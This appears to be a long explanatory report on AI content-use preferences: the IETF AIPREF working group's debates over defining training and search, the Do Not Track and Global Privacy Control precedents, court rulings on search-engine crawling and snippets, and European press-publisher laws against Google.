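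The working group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, covers a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, preference registries, and auditing of AI training. At the group's first meeting, in March 2025, one engineer questioned the exclusion of authentication. Others answered that this work could happen elsewhere and that they did not want to reopen the charter, according to notes in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group*.

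These limits keep the group from exercising the most obviously political powers. They also mean AIPREF may give the trail site's owner a precise way to refuse training but no way to find out whether anyone complied. Under the charter, the group still defines the vocabulary, which determines what an owner can refuse.

### The failed last call

The early drafts had one very broad category, automated processing, containing narrower ones such as AI training, generative AI training and search. An owner could refuse everything but allow search. Open Future (2026) notes that the training definitions hardly changed between the first draft and the summer of 2025, while most of the discussion at the July meeting concerned a separate category for AI use. Even so, IETF minutes (2025) show that the group planned to submit its documents in August.

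The chairs issued the last call in September, and several participants objected to the whole approach. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains their main objection, which is that AI is a technique, so a preference against it resembles a preference against programs written in Python. Search companies had also told the group that they both train and use models to produce search results. A site that refused AI training but allowed search might therefore have asked for something no search engine could deliver. On 23 September the IETF moved the group's deadline from August 2025 to August 2026.

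This was a real technical flaw, but repairing it meant deciding how much a search company may do with pages whose owner wants only a link. In October, at a meeting in Zürich, the group tried to avoid the problem by defining uses according to their results. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes this as a move from input-based to output-based categories. Microsoft had proposed something similar, based on what a system displays. Under the new draft, an owner could refuse to let a page be used to produce a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) or for "AI output", meaning anything an AI system generates from the page and presents to its user. Search became a special case of AI output, limited to links and word-for-word excerpts.

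Engineers could then build the inside of a search engine however they liked. But if a chatbot reads the trail review while preparing an answer, it is hard to guarantee that nothing from the review reaches the answer, and harder still when one company's AI agent passes its results to another company's agent.

The next meeting, in Montreal in November, went badly. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which is AI-generated and carries a warning that it may be inaccurate, describes the group as "back to square one". The official minutes don't use that phrase but give a similar impression. Martin Thomson, an editor of the drafts, got a laugh by saying that the previous definition of search was better. Ted Hardie was "definitely more confused now than earlier", and Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, wondered whether the group needed a new charter. Participants did agree that search should not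 be a subcategory of AI output.

### Refusing uses nobody has thought of

The hardest argument in Montreal was over the broad category of automated processing. According to Thomson's slides for the IETF, the case for the category was that it would cover unexpected uses, and the case against was that it would have unintended consequences.

The trail site's owner, for example, could not have refused AI training by name in 2015, because hardly anyone outside the field was discussing it. A general refusal of automated processing would have covered training, but it would also have covered software that translates the reviews or reads them aloud, which the owner would probably have welcomed.

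Thomson suggested that technical standards may be poorly suited to this conflict and that legislators or regulators might have to resolve it. He argued that a site owner can object to every automated use and that this preference is trivial to define, so calling it too broad is a poor reason to leave it out. Had such a signal existed earlier, it might have made AI models harder to develop, or given authors a starting point for negotiating payment. Whether either result is good depends on what one thinks of AI and of the people who supply its material. The standard could include the broad category and leave its effect to the law.

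Victoria Noble of the EFF also thought that weighing the costs and benefits was a task for policy, not standards bodies, but she disagreed about what the standard should contain. She opposed a catch-all category in principle because it would inevitably include good uses that nobody had anticipated. The group found no consensus and removed the category.

That removal favours the developers of the next unforeseen use of web pages. Site owners will have no standard way to refuse that use in advance, so its developers can start work with no refusal to consider. Any rule that drops contested categories favours whoever benefits most when owners express no preference. This is good evidence for the premise, since the engineers affected how value is divided even by declining to decide.

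Participants also disagreed about whether the preferences would be binding. According to the AI-generated summary, one expected the European Commission to treat an IETF extension of robots.txt as binding through the code of practice for AI developers. Paul Keller of Open Future, the vocabulary's other editor, disputed that European law made any of the work mandatory. A broad category would have alarmed far fewer people if everyone had believed that the preferences were not binding.

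### The quarrel over search

By March 2026 the chairs had cut down the vocabulary and were aiming for a "minimum viable product". Minutes from the IETF (2026) record a concern that sites which refuse AI training could disappear from search results, which some participants considered an imbalance of power. That concern has little to do with wording, because a search company that supplies most of a site's visitors can attach conditions to search that the site cannot realistically reject.

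The group met in Toronto for three days in April. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that some questions were technical and quick to settle. A draft definition referred to "large" AI models, and nobody could justify a threshold, so the group deleted the word. It also agreed that training should include low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model with less computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Otherwise a company could use that method to train on pages whose owners had refused training.

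Participants spent longer on whether the definition of training should include models that only classify things. A small group met over lunch and drafted a definition that left out simple classifiers, such as spam filters and tools that detect images of child abuse. The next day, some participants objected that a company could train a model for classification and later use it to generate text. In a poll, the room strongly preferred a broader definition that covered all AI models. By 19 August, the draft by Keller and Thomson was narrow again, covering only models used to generate synthetic content. Engineers know best how easily a classifier can be turned into a generator, but their expertise does not settle whether a newspaper should be able to stop its articles from being used to train a spam filter.

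The argument over the word "verbatim" had a better outcome: open discussion among people with different interests led to a compromise. Limiting search results to verbatim excerpts would stop search engines from paraphrasing an article so fully that nobody needs to open it, but it would also stop them from translating an excerpt or reading it to a blind user. Participants voted three to one to delete the word. The August draft then allowed "non-substantive changes" for accessibility but excluded summaries, the use publishers feared most.

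The group also had to decide whether a site that allows search also allows the search company to train models on its pages. Search ranking depends on such models, so prohibiting the training would be unworkable. Some participants feared that search companies would train general models and claim the training was for search. The draft restricts models trained under that permission to use in search, but a site owner cannot check whether a company complies, and the charter prevents the group from working on audits.

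New wording has not resolved the dispute over AI use, the category that covers most grounding. Supporters told the Toronto meeting that crawling for AI answers was replacing traffic from search, and that answers could damage a publisher's reputation, for example by merging several recipes into a "Frankenstein" dish. An opponent replied that controlling what people do with information once it is published conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The two sides disagree about what publishing entitles a reader to do. The August draft omitted the category and defined only training and search. The category returned in the September version, after another meeting and an argument on the mailing list about which pages count as supplied directly by a user.

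The new deadline of August 2026 also passed. In early November, Nottingham was collecting unresolved issues for the IETF's meeting in San Francisco and asking members about another meeting in February 2027.

### Whether the text may imply obedience

On the second day in Toronto, the group discussed what its document should say about obeying preferences. One proposal was that a website's terms of use should prevail "as a matter of law" over any conflicting signal. Others pointed out that the site's owner writes those terms alone, unlike those of a negotiated contract, and that their legal force varies between countries. One participant said that the IETF had no mandate to rank legal instruments.

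In contrast to the first proposal, the second would have kept some form of the draft's list of reasons why someone might justifiably ignore a preference, such as academic research or accessibility. Supporters argued that libraries and universities tend to avoid legal risk and might otherwise treat every preference as a prohibition. One person suggested turning the examples into formal exclusions. An opponent answered that writing such exceptions amounted to setting policy on internet access, which the charter did not permit. The next day, others objected that a paragraph about historical practice relied too heavily on American ideas such as fair use.

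During the Toronto meeting, Thomson (2026) proposed new wording in *Understanding preferences*, a message to the mailing list, because there had been "a lot of confusion about what this document achieves". The August draft clarifies that whoever receives a preference chooses whether to follow it. The draft does not ensure that anyone follows a preference or address when they should, and it does not cover the laws and contracts that might require them to follow it or the purposes that might justify refusing.

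The engineers stayed within their mandate by declining to answer the question. As a result, a university lawyer who reads the document will learn that exceptions to copyright still apply, but not whether a research project is a good reason to ignore a refusal. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, published in the newsletter digitalmedusa, similarly complains that the debate neglects the people who use AI tools. A publisher that refuses broadly may also be refusing the summaries and translations those people rely on. Publishers and AI companies have reasons to send someone to every meeting, while a person who needs an article in simpler language has the same right to attend but is unlikely to know about the meetings.

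### A draft with no standing

On 30 October 2026, while the group was still arguing, four companies went ahead with the part closest to agreement by promising to honour Kelley's robots.txt token for refusing AI training. The draft has "no formal standing" in the standards process, according to its IETF page.

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and people submit more than a thousand a year, according to Alissa Cooper, a former IETF chair who now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. A working group "adopts" a draft when it has rough consensus to pursue that approach. AIPREF has adopted the vocabulary and the document on attaching preferences to content, but when Cooper wrote on 4 November it had not yet considered Kelley's draft. It may adopt the draft, merge it into the attachment document or do neither.

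Cooper argues that if site owners add the token to their files because the four largest search and AI providers read it, it will become the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides. The IETF's AIPREF working group could then approve a system already in use or publish a rival that fewer crawlers support. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had taken an active part in AIPREF. OpenAI had contributed very little, although it presented its promise as part of a shared effort.

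The companies relied on part of the standards process. The token takes its definition of training from AIPREF, so the group's months of argument about classifiers determine what the four companies have promised to respect. But the companies chose which of the group's definitions to use. AIPREF had also provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search, after a longer and more heated debate, and Cooper points out that Kelley could have used that definition too. Google and Microsoft, which supply nearly all web search, could then have offered sites a simple way to allow search and refuse training.

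She also notes that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model produces answers. The token gives sites a common way to refuse training, which was already the easiest use to refuse. Site owners still depend on each company's separate controls for AI answers, which are more likely to replace a visit to the trail site. The token's narrow scope may have an innocent explanation, since definitions of AI use were unfinished and a small proposal is easier to deploy. Even so, crawler operators decided which preferences site owners could express first, and the IETF could not make them choose differently.

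### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two privacy signals show what can happen to a machine-readable preference after engineers define it. Both are browser settings that add one short line to each request the browser sends.

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added the header `DNT: 1` to web requests, to tell websites and advertising companies that the user did not want to be followed from site to site. Firefox introduced it in 2011, and other major browsers followed. Also in 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium formed a working group to define how companies should respond to the signal. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates disagreed for years about what counted as tracking and which uses of data should still be allowed. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn the setting on by default. Advertisers replied that a default was not a user's choice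 and that they would not honour it. The main American alliance of advertising companies left the working group in 2013.

California passed a law that year, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track. A site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal, and many did. The consortium closed the working group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the specification, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

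A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. Robin Berjon, one of its original authors, later proposed using regulation to enforce publishers' preferences. The signal, `Sec-GPC: 1`, is technically about as simple as Do Not Track, but California residents already had a legal right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and regulations in force since August 2020 required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid use of that right. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, who had accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado began requiring businesses to honour Global Privacy Control in 2024. Another Californian law will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

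The comparison supports the view that a signal which costs companies money needs legal backing, but the two signals also differ in what they request. Global Privacy Control requests less, and it was designed to fit an existing legal right to refuse the sale or sharing of data, whereas the Do Not Track group had to work out for itself what it was asking companies to stop. The clear definition may have contributed as much to compliance as the threat of a penalty, but that definition also came from legislation. Even with the law, compliance was incomplete. In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared to ignore the signal.

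A voluntary signal for AI preferences is more promising than the fate of Do Not Track suggests. The named training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic already obeyed robots.txt in tests, while Do Not Track never had comparable support from the companies it addressed. Far fewer companies also need to agree. Commitments from four would cover much of the market for AI models and search, while online advertising involved thousands of firms.

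An opt-out standard for AI training is also less promising than Global Privacy Control because compliance is harder to check and the legal basis is weaker. An investigator can visit a website with Global Privacy Control switched on and record which advertising companies still receive data, but cannot watch a company select its training material. Californians have a statutory right over the sale of their own data, whereas a site owner may not hold the copyright in everything on the site, and many countries have not settled whether training needs permission at all.

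A publisher's refusal can also affect the public more than a consumer's. When a hiker stops a shop from selling her browsing history, the shop and its advertisers lose something, but the public's access to information hardly changes. Researchers and readers may lose something too when a publisher refuses every automated use of its archive. A legislature that copied California's rule for AI preferences would still have to decide which uses a publisher may not refuse, a choice that Global Privacy Control did not require.

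The 2012 dispute over Internet Explorer's Do Not Track default may well recur. Shoptet's template refuses AI training on behalf of thousands of Czech shops, and an AI developer could call those refusals invalid, as advertisers did with Internet Explorer's signal, because a default does not express an individual's choice. AIPREF's vocabulary does not help either side, since a preference in robots.txt can be traced only to the server, not to whoever chose it.

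### A language for the law to use

AIPREF is writing a vocabulary for stating preferences and never set out to settle who deserves what, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Every legislature remains free to decide what legal effect those preferences have. Keller and Thomson intend the vocabulary for countries where a preference creates legal obligations as well as for countries where it doesn't. If a site's preference is unknown, the draft leaves the default to others, so one country could treat silence as permission and another as refusal while using the same files.

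The law also needs a shared standard. European law lets rightholders refuse text and data mining, but Nottingham observed in 2024 that it did not specify how. If every publisher words its refusal differently, developers cannot read millions of refusals automatically, and courts have to decide case by case whether a refusal was clear enough.

In *Copyright & AI*, the Disruptive Competition Project urges the European Commission to rely on consensus-based bodies such as the IETF and not to mandate existing methods such as the TDM Reservation Protocol. The project, which belongs to a trade association whose members include Google, fears that these methods would fragment the web and raise costs.

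AIPREF's history shows a drawback of that advice, which is that a regulator that waits for rough consensus gives the companies it may want to regulate a say in when it can start. Waiting doesn't prevent fragmentation either. Wolters Kluwer links the group's slow progress to the appearance of rival vocabularies, including Cloudflare's signals and a protocol from a publishers' initiative called Really Simple Licensing. In Montreal, one participant had worried that if AIPREF did not define the broad category of use, someone else would.

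California's regulation took effect about two months before Global Privacy Control launched. It described what a signal had to communicate without naming a format, which engineers then supplied. The legislature had already decided that people should be able to refuse the sale of their data, so the engineers did not have to agree on that. AIPREF's members had no comparable decision to work from, so they argued about who should benefit while they were defining "search".

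## How courts dealt with search engines

Global Privacy Control had a statute behind it, but no statute ever defined what a search engine's crawler may take, so between 2000 and 2015 judges applied existing property and copyright law to search engines, one lawsuit at a time. Their decisions are the best evidence on the fourth premise, that law and robots.txt together settled the terms for search. AI developers now cite several of these decisions to defend training.

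### Crawling as trespass

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. Its crawler sent eBay, the largest of them, about 100,000 requests a day. In April 1999 eBay allowed this for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. They disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge would get the listings. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a shopper ran a search, which would put less load on its servers, while Bidder's Edge wanted to keep its own copy of the listings. The talks failed. eBay prohibited uninvited crawlers in its robots.txt file, and by the end of November it had blocked 169 IP addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by routing its requests through other people's servers.

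In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), the federal judge Ronald Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site until the case went to trial. He relied on trespass to chattels, a rule against interfering with other people's movable property. He reasoned that eBay's servers were private property and that eBay could set conditions on public access. He treated eBay's robots.txt file, its letters to Bidder's Edge and its attempts to block the company's crawlers as notice that they had no permission.

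eBay had more difficulty showing harm. By its own figures, the crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of requests, and eBay could not identify a lost customer or a slower page. Judge Whyte reasoned that if he allowed this crawler, others would follow, and together they could overload the site. In 2003, the California Supreme Court narrowed the trespass doctrine in a case about unwanted emails to Intel's employees. It held that electronic messages are not a trespass if they neither damage a computer system nor impair its working. A trespass claim against a crawler that uses 1% of a server's spare capacity would therefore be weak in California today.

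The order restricted only access, so Bidder's Edge could still use any eBay listings it gathered without a crawler. Whyte also declined to decide what would be best for the internet as a whole, calling the court "poorly suited" to balance the exchange of information against the incentive to create it. Standards engineers later said something similar about themselves.

### Thumbnails

Arriba Soft's search engine displayed its results as thumbnails. Its crawler downloaded each picture at full size, made a small, low-resolution copy and then deleted the full-size copy. Leslie Kelly, a photographer, discovered 35 of his own pictures among the thumbnails. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (Nelson, 2003), the federal appeals court that covers the western states held that the thumbnails were fair use.

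Kelly's photographs were art, whereas Arriba's thumbnails helped people find pictures and blurred when enlarged. Kelly earned money from his website through advertising, books and travel packages. The court expected the thumbnails to bring people to his site, so they were unlikely to reduce his sales. The court did not decide whether Arriba could also show the full-size photographs inside its own pages, which would have given users less reason to visit Kelly's site.

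The same court went further four years later. Perfect 10 sold subscribers access to photographs of nude models on a password-protected part of its site, which Google did not index. But other websites had reposted the pictures without permission, and Google's image search made thumbnails of those copies. Perfect 10 also licensed small versions of its pictures for mobile phones, so here the thumbnails could in principle replace something it sold, and a lower court had thought this harm likely.

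In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, Judge Ikuta (2007) called the harm that Google's thumbnails might do to Perfect 10's sales of small pictures for phones hypothetical, because the lower court had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone. A search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and the court thought this new purpose and its public benefit outweighed the possible loss. It also held that Google did not itself display the full-size pictures when it framed them in its results, since the user's browser fetched them from other websites. A robots.txt file on Perfect 10's own site would not have affected those copies.

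### When silence counted as permission

For many years Google's results included a "Cached" link, which opened Google's stored copy of a page. Site owners could prevent this by adding a "no-archive" tag to the page. Over three days in January 2004, Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, wrote 51 works. He registered the copyrights and put the works on a website whose robots.txt file allowed every crawler. He knew about the tag but left it out, waited for Google to index the pages, then sued for $2.55 million.

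Judge Jones (2006), in *Blake A. Field v. Google, Inc*, ruled that Google had an implied licence to cache Field's pages, meaning permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. Field knew that Google would cache his pages and how to prevent it, and he chose not to. Google could not contact the owners of billions of pages to ask what they wanted. The judge also found fair use, and counted in Google's favour that it honoured the opt-out tag and removed Field's cached pages as soon as it heard of the lawsuit, before Field had formally served it.

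The case is weak support for a general rule that a site owner's silence grants a licence. It involved a man who set a trap, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. According to the docket, the court granted a proposed order that Google had submitted, so Google's lawyers may have written much of the reasoning. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) nevertheless draws on the case to argue that courts implicitly require site owners to publish a robots.txt file with exclusions if they want to avoid granting a licence.

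A Pennsylvania court followed Field in 2008, in a suit that the writer Gordon Parker brought against Yahoo and Microsoft over cached copies of his work. Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008) reports that Parker admitted he had deliberately not used robots.txt, and that the court treated this as conclusive. According to Pinsent Masons, the judge wrote that silence can amount to a licence "especially where the plaintiff knows of the defendant's use and encourages it". But she let part of the claim continue because the search engines might have kept displaying the copies after learning from his lawsuit that he objected, and an objection can end a licence implied by silence.

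### Twenty million books

Google scanned more than 20 million library books and let anyone search their full text. A search showed up to three snippets, each a few lines long. The authors who sued in 2005 had not put these books on the web, so robots.txt was irrelevant to the case. Rightsholders could ask Google to stop showing snippets, as Midpage's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* notes, but Google had copied the books before asking anyone.

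In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2015), the plaintiffs argued that digitising entire books was not a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, and that the snippets provided a substitute for their work. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. It reasoned that Google had to copy whole books to make them fully searchable, and that the amount the public could read mattered more than the amount Google copied. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Holds that Google's Searchable, Digital Google Books and Library Project* (2015) quotes the court's view that snippets would satisfy someone's interest in the author's writing only in a "rare case".

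The court accepted that the service might cause "some loss of sales", according to a summary by the U.S. Copyright Office. The court's example was a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio. If a snippet from a biography shows that the year was 1921, the student no longer needs the book. But the biographer's copyright doesn't cover facts such as the year, so the court gave this kind of lost sale little weight.

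### When the excerpt replaced the article

Meltwater sold a news-monitoring service to companies and government agencies. Its crawlers scanned about 162,000 news websites a day, and subscribers received excerpts from articles that matched their keywords. An excerpt usually contained the headline, up to 300 characters from the opening of the article, and a shorter passage around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from licences, sued Meltwater over its use of 33 articles.

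In *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013), the news monitoring service Meltwater argued that it was a search engine. Judge Denise Cote assumed that real search engines make transformative use of the pages they index, then considered whether Meltwater worked like one. Its subscribers had received at least 22,297 excerpts from 24 of the 33 articles at issue, and had clicked through to the 33 articles a total of 21 times. The average click-through rate was about 0.08%, and Meltwater refused to hand over wider figures. One employee had recommended telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". Some excerpts contained more than 30% of an article, and one contained 61%. Rival monitoring services paid AP for the same kind of excerpt. Cote found that Meltwater's service replaced AP's and was not fair use.

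Meltwater's other defence was an implied licence. AP had not required the newspapers that published its articles to block crawlers in robots.txt, so Meltwater argued that it had permission. Cote rejected this for several reasons:

- It would make copyright owners responsible for preventing copying, when the law requires the copier to show that it had permission.
- A missing rule is no evidence that the owner and the crawler's operator agreed about anything. The licence would cover every crawler in the world, whatever it did with the articles.
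- Meltwater had offered no evidence that robots.txt could tell a crawler which uses the owner allowed.
- AP licensed some crawlers, so it and its licensees would have to update their files whenever the list of customers changed.

Her last reason was that treating silence as a licence for everyone would make the web less open. Most people want search engines to visit as many sites as possible, but sites worried about copying would have to turn crawlers away. Defenders of open crawling usually argue the reverse, that giving refusals legal force will close the web.

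Cote distinguished the two cached-page cases because Field and Parker knew that the search engines would honour a tag and chose not to use it, whereas Meltwater reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions. She added that a crawler needs no licence if its use of a page is fair, and that a missing robots.txt rule does not license unfair use. Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* objected that each part of this reasoning could be used against an ordinary search engine. No higher court reviewed the reasoning, because the parties dropped their remaining claims in July 2013, according to Justia's *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc. et al*.

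### Belgium and Germany

European copyright law has no general fair use defence. Courts there could allow search engines only under narrower exceptions or on the basis of some form of consent, and courts in two countries reached opposite results.

Copiepresse, which managed rights for Belgium's French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google in 2006. Google News displayed headlines and opening lines from the newspapers' articles, and Google's cached links sometimes opened articles that the newspapers had since moved behind a paywall. Google replied that any newspaper could have opted out with robots.txt or the no-archive tag. The Brussels courts rejected this argument in 2007 and again on appeal in 2011. They held that copyright requires permission in advance, so an owner's failure to object does not count as consent. They also rejected Google's reliance on the exceptions for quotation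 and news reporting.

In July 2011 Google removed the newspapers from its ordinary search results as well, saying that the judgment in their favour required it. The newspapers protested, and Google restored them within days, after they made clear that they would not claim penalties for being listed. The two sides settled in December 2012.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided its first *Vorschaubilder* ("thumbnails") case in April 2010. An artist had put pictures of her work on her own website, and Google's image search displayed thumbnails of them. The court held that this use needed permission, that no exception covered it, and that she had not granted Google a licence. But she had published the pictures without using the available technical means to keep them out of image search, and the court held that Google could understand this as simple consent, which makes a use lawful without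 giving the user any right to it. It reasoned that people who put pictures on the open web have to expect the uses that are customary there. An owner could withdraw consent, but only by using those technical means, because a search engine that processes pictures automatically cannot take account of individual letters.

A second judgment, in October 2011, concerned a photographer who had allowed some websites to publish a picture. Google's thumbnails came from other sites that had no permission. The court held that his consent extended to those copies too, since a search engine cannot distinguish authorised copies from unauthorised ones. A third judgment, in 2017, concerned pictures that customers of a photograph seller had copied from its password-protected pages and posted elsewhere. The seller had never put these pictures on the open web, so the search service could not rely on consent.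 The court based its decision on the importance of search engines to the internet, and held that their operators do not have to check whether each picture was posted lawfully before displaying a thumbnail.

The Brussels and Karlsruhe rulings differ partly because a cached article can replace the original in a way that a thumbnail can't. The courts also treated site owners' silence differently. The Belgian judges asked whether the newspapers had agreed, while the German judges asked what a search engine could reasonably infer.

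### Custom first, law afterwards

Yahoo, Google, Excite and AltaVista already respected robots.txt when Whyte ruled in May 2000, before any of the decisions above, so those decisions cannot explain why they obeyed it. The search engines may have feared lawsuits, but the timing fits Berjon's explanation, that competition restrained them, better than it fits the fourth premise. The courts did settle how much a search engine could show. In the United States, they allowed thumbnails and snippets but not long news excerpts sold to subscribers.

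Robots.txt and its companion tags also mattered less in court than people often assume. They were decisive in the German consent cases and the two American cases about cached pages. In the thumbnail cases, the American appeals courts relied on fair use and did not count the owner's ability to refuse among their reasons, so Arriba would probably have won even if robots.txt had never existed.

In the cases they won, search engines generally directed people to the source, showed too little of the work to replace it, and let owners who objected opt out. Field v. Google is an exception on the second point, because a cached link opened the entire page. Judge Jones still ruled for Google, noting that nobody had produced evidence that readers used the cached copy instead of visiting the original page.

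### Whether the search cases cover training

Training fails the first of these tests, because a finished model does not need the trail site and sends nobody there. As a developer could point out, fair use has never required the copier to bring the owner customers, but in Kelly's case the visitors were the main reason to think the copying would do no harm.

The second test is a closer call. Nobody reads the copy of the ridge path review that a developer uses for training, just as nobody looked at the full-size pictures that Arriba downloaded and deleted. But the trained model may occasionally reproduce a passage. More often, it will produce a new guide to mountain walks that competes with the trail site without repeating any of its sentences. Courts did not have to consider this kind of competition in the search cases, because the search engines did not write guides of their own.

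Site owners can refuse crawlers, but refusing does not affect copies already taken. Google could quickly delete Field's cached pages, but a developer would need considerable work to remove one review from a trained model, if it could be done at all.

The Google Books decision gives developers their best argument. Google copied millions of complete works without permission, most of which were or may have been still in copyright, and it also used them to count how often words appeared over time. It won because it used the copies to produce information about the books. Developers can argue that training does the same thing on a larger scale, because it extracts patterns of language and not the expression itself. The opponents' best argument is that Google's copies helped people find books, whereas a model that writes text serves the same purpose as the text it learned from. In ruling against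 Meltwater, Cote made the general point that using a search engine's technology does not give a company a search engine's legal position.

The search cases therefore support the act of copying more strongly than the product. American courts now face the question of how much weight to give the product in the AI training cases.

Implied licence is a much weaker basis for training than for search. Field knew what Google would do with his pages, while the owner of a trail site in 2015 had no idea that anyone would train a chatbot on the site. More than half of the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. Even the German approach covers only customary uses, and training was not customary when most of the web's pages went up.

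That could change as signals improve. One of Cote's reasons was that nobody had shown robots.txt could distinguish between uses. Kelley's token for refusing AI training does make that distinction, and four large companies have publicised it. A developer could argue in 2028 that any site owner who left the token out knew about training and accepted it. On that argument, the token's absence would be evidence of consent from the great majority of sites, which never use it. But Cote's other reasons would still apply, especially the one about who has to prove permission. A standard could also prevent the problem by stating that a missing signal expresses no preference, as AIPREF's vocabulary does, although a court would not have to follow it.

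### Whether they cover AI answers

An AI answer looks more like search, since it can link to the pages behind it. In a fair use case, the defendant has to supply evidence of whether people follow those links. Meltwater also provided links, and it lost partly because it would not show how often people followed them. A court would want to know how many people who see an AI answer go on to open a source. AI companies have those figures but publishers mostly do not, and the ratios of pages crawled to visitors referred do not measure this.

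American courts have ruled differently on uses that replace the original. If a chatbot tells a hiker that the ridge path ices over in November, the trail site loses a visit over a fact, like the biographer whose book supplied the year of Roosevelt's illness, and copyright does not protect traffic. Meltwater, by contrast, copied AP's sentences word for word. A chatbot that restates the facts in its own words is safer than Meltwater was, even if it sends the trail site fewer readers than a search engine would. A chatbot that closely follows the structure and phrasing of the site's review is in more danger, and many answers will fall somewhere between.

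Publishers today can point to AI companies that pay for content, an advantage that Field and Kelly lacked. Jones found no market in which search engines paid to display cached pages, and he saw no sign that one would develop. AP, by contrast, could point to rivals of Meltwater that paid for excerpts. But this argument can become circular. As Jones pointed out when Field tried it, any use would harm the owner if the unpaid fee itself counted as harm. A court has to decide whether the market is one that authors would normally expect to develop, and some AI companies may have signed licences only to avoid being sued.

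AI answers fared worst on how easily site owners could refuse. Field could have added a tag in seconds and stayed in Google's results. Google offered no separate control for its AI summaries until June 2026, and the shared training token does not cover answers. A judge who followed Field's case would find it hard to infer consent from an owner's silence when the only way to object was to disappear from search.

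## How legislatures and competition authorities dealt with search engines

Long before AI answers existed, newspapers complained that they could block Google only by giving up the readers it sent them. When they asked Google for money, it pointed out that any of them could keep it out with two lines of robots.txt. From 2013 onwards, several parliaments concluded that a right to refuse was worth little to publishers who depended on those readers, but their first attempts to give publishers something better went badly.

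### Germany's free licence

Suppose ten newspapers cover the same election. If all ten refuse to appear in Google's search results, Google has poor coverage of the election and a reason to pay them. If only one refuses, readers click on the other nine and Google is hardly affected. Each newspaper therefore does best by staying in the results whatever the others do, even if all ten would gain by leaving together. Competition law generally stops them from agreeing to do so.

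Germany tried to strengthen publishers with a new property right. From 1 August 2013, commercial search engines and similar services needed a press publisher's permission to show parts of an article during its first year. Single words and very small excerpts were exempt, but Parliament did not define "very small". VG Media, a society that collected fees for many publishers, asked for up to 11% of Google's related revenue.

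Google refused to pay, and in October 2014 it announced that it would cut entries for VG Media's members in its results to a headline and a link, with no excerpt or picture. Most of these publishers soon gave Google a free licence. Axel Springer, which publishes Bild and Die Welt, withheld one for four of its sites for about two weeks. It reported that visits from Google's search results fell by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%, and then granted the licence.

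These figures cover one company for two weeks, and Springer wanted to prove that Google was too powerful. Springer's decision to give in is stronger evidence, because it had lobbied for the law for years. The four sites had lost only their excerpts and were still in Google's index.

The German law was aimed at Google but gave it an advantage over some smaller rivals. The portals T-Online, GMX and Web.de dropped VG Media's publishers from their search results to avoid claims, while Google kept them under its free licence. In 2015 the German competition authority declined to open proceedings against Google, reasoning that even a dominant company did not have to risk large damages under an unclear law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice found the law unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft.

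### Spain's compulsory fee

A Spanish law that took effect on 1 January 2015 required news aggregators to pay publishers a fee for showing excerpts. Publishers could not waive the fee, whereas German publishers had been able to waive theirs for Google. Google closed Google News in Spain two weeks before the law took effect but continued to offer ordinary search results there.

The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal later compared the browsing of Spaniards who had used Google News with that of similar people who had not. After the closure, the former users viewed about 10% fewer pages on news sites. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large publishers saw no significant change in overall traffic. Readers can go straight to the front page of a paper they already read, such as El País, but they are less likely to discover a small regional paper that way.

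Spain's compulsory fee for news excerpts applied even to publishers who would have offered their excerpts for free to gain readers. Google News returned to Spain in June 2022, after the country replaced the fee with a right that each publisher could license on its own terms.

### Article 15 and the French fines

The new Spanish rule came from the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. Article 15 gives press publishers the right, for two years, to authorise or forbid internet services' use of their publications online. Links, single words and "very short extracts" are exempt.

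France was the first country to write Article 15 into national law, and Google again refused to pay. It announced that it would show excerpts and pictures only from publishers who let it do so for free, and most of them agreed. This time a competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, intervened. It looked at 32 press titles and found that search engines, chiefly Google, supplied between 26% and 90% of the visits that reached them from other sites. In April 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate in good faith, because Google had probably abused its dominant position by demanding free licences from publishers who could not do without it. In July 2021 it fined Google €500 million for disobeying that order.

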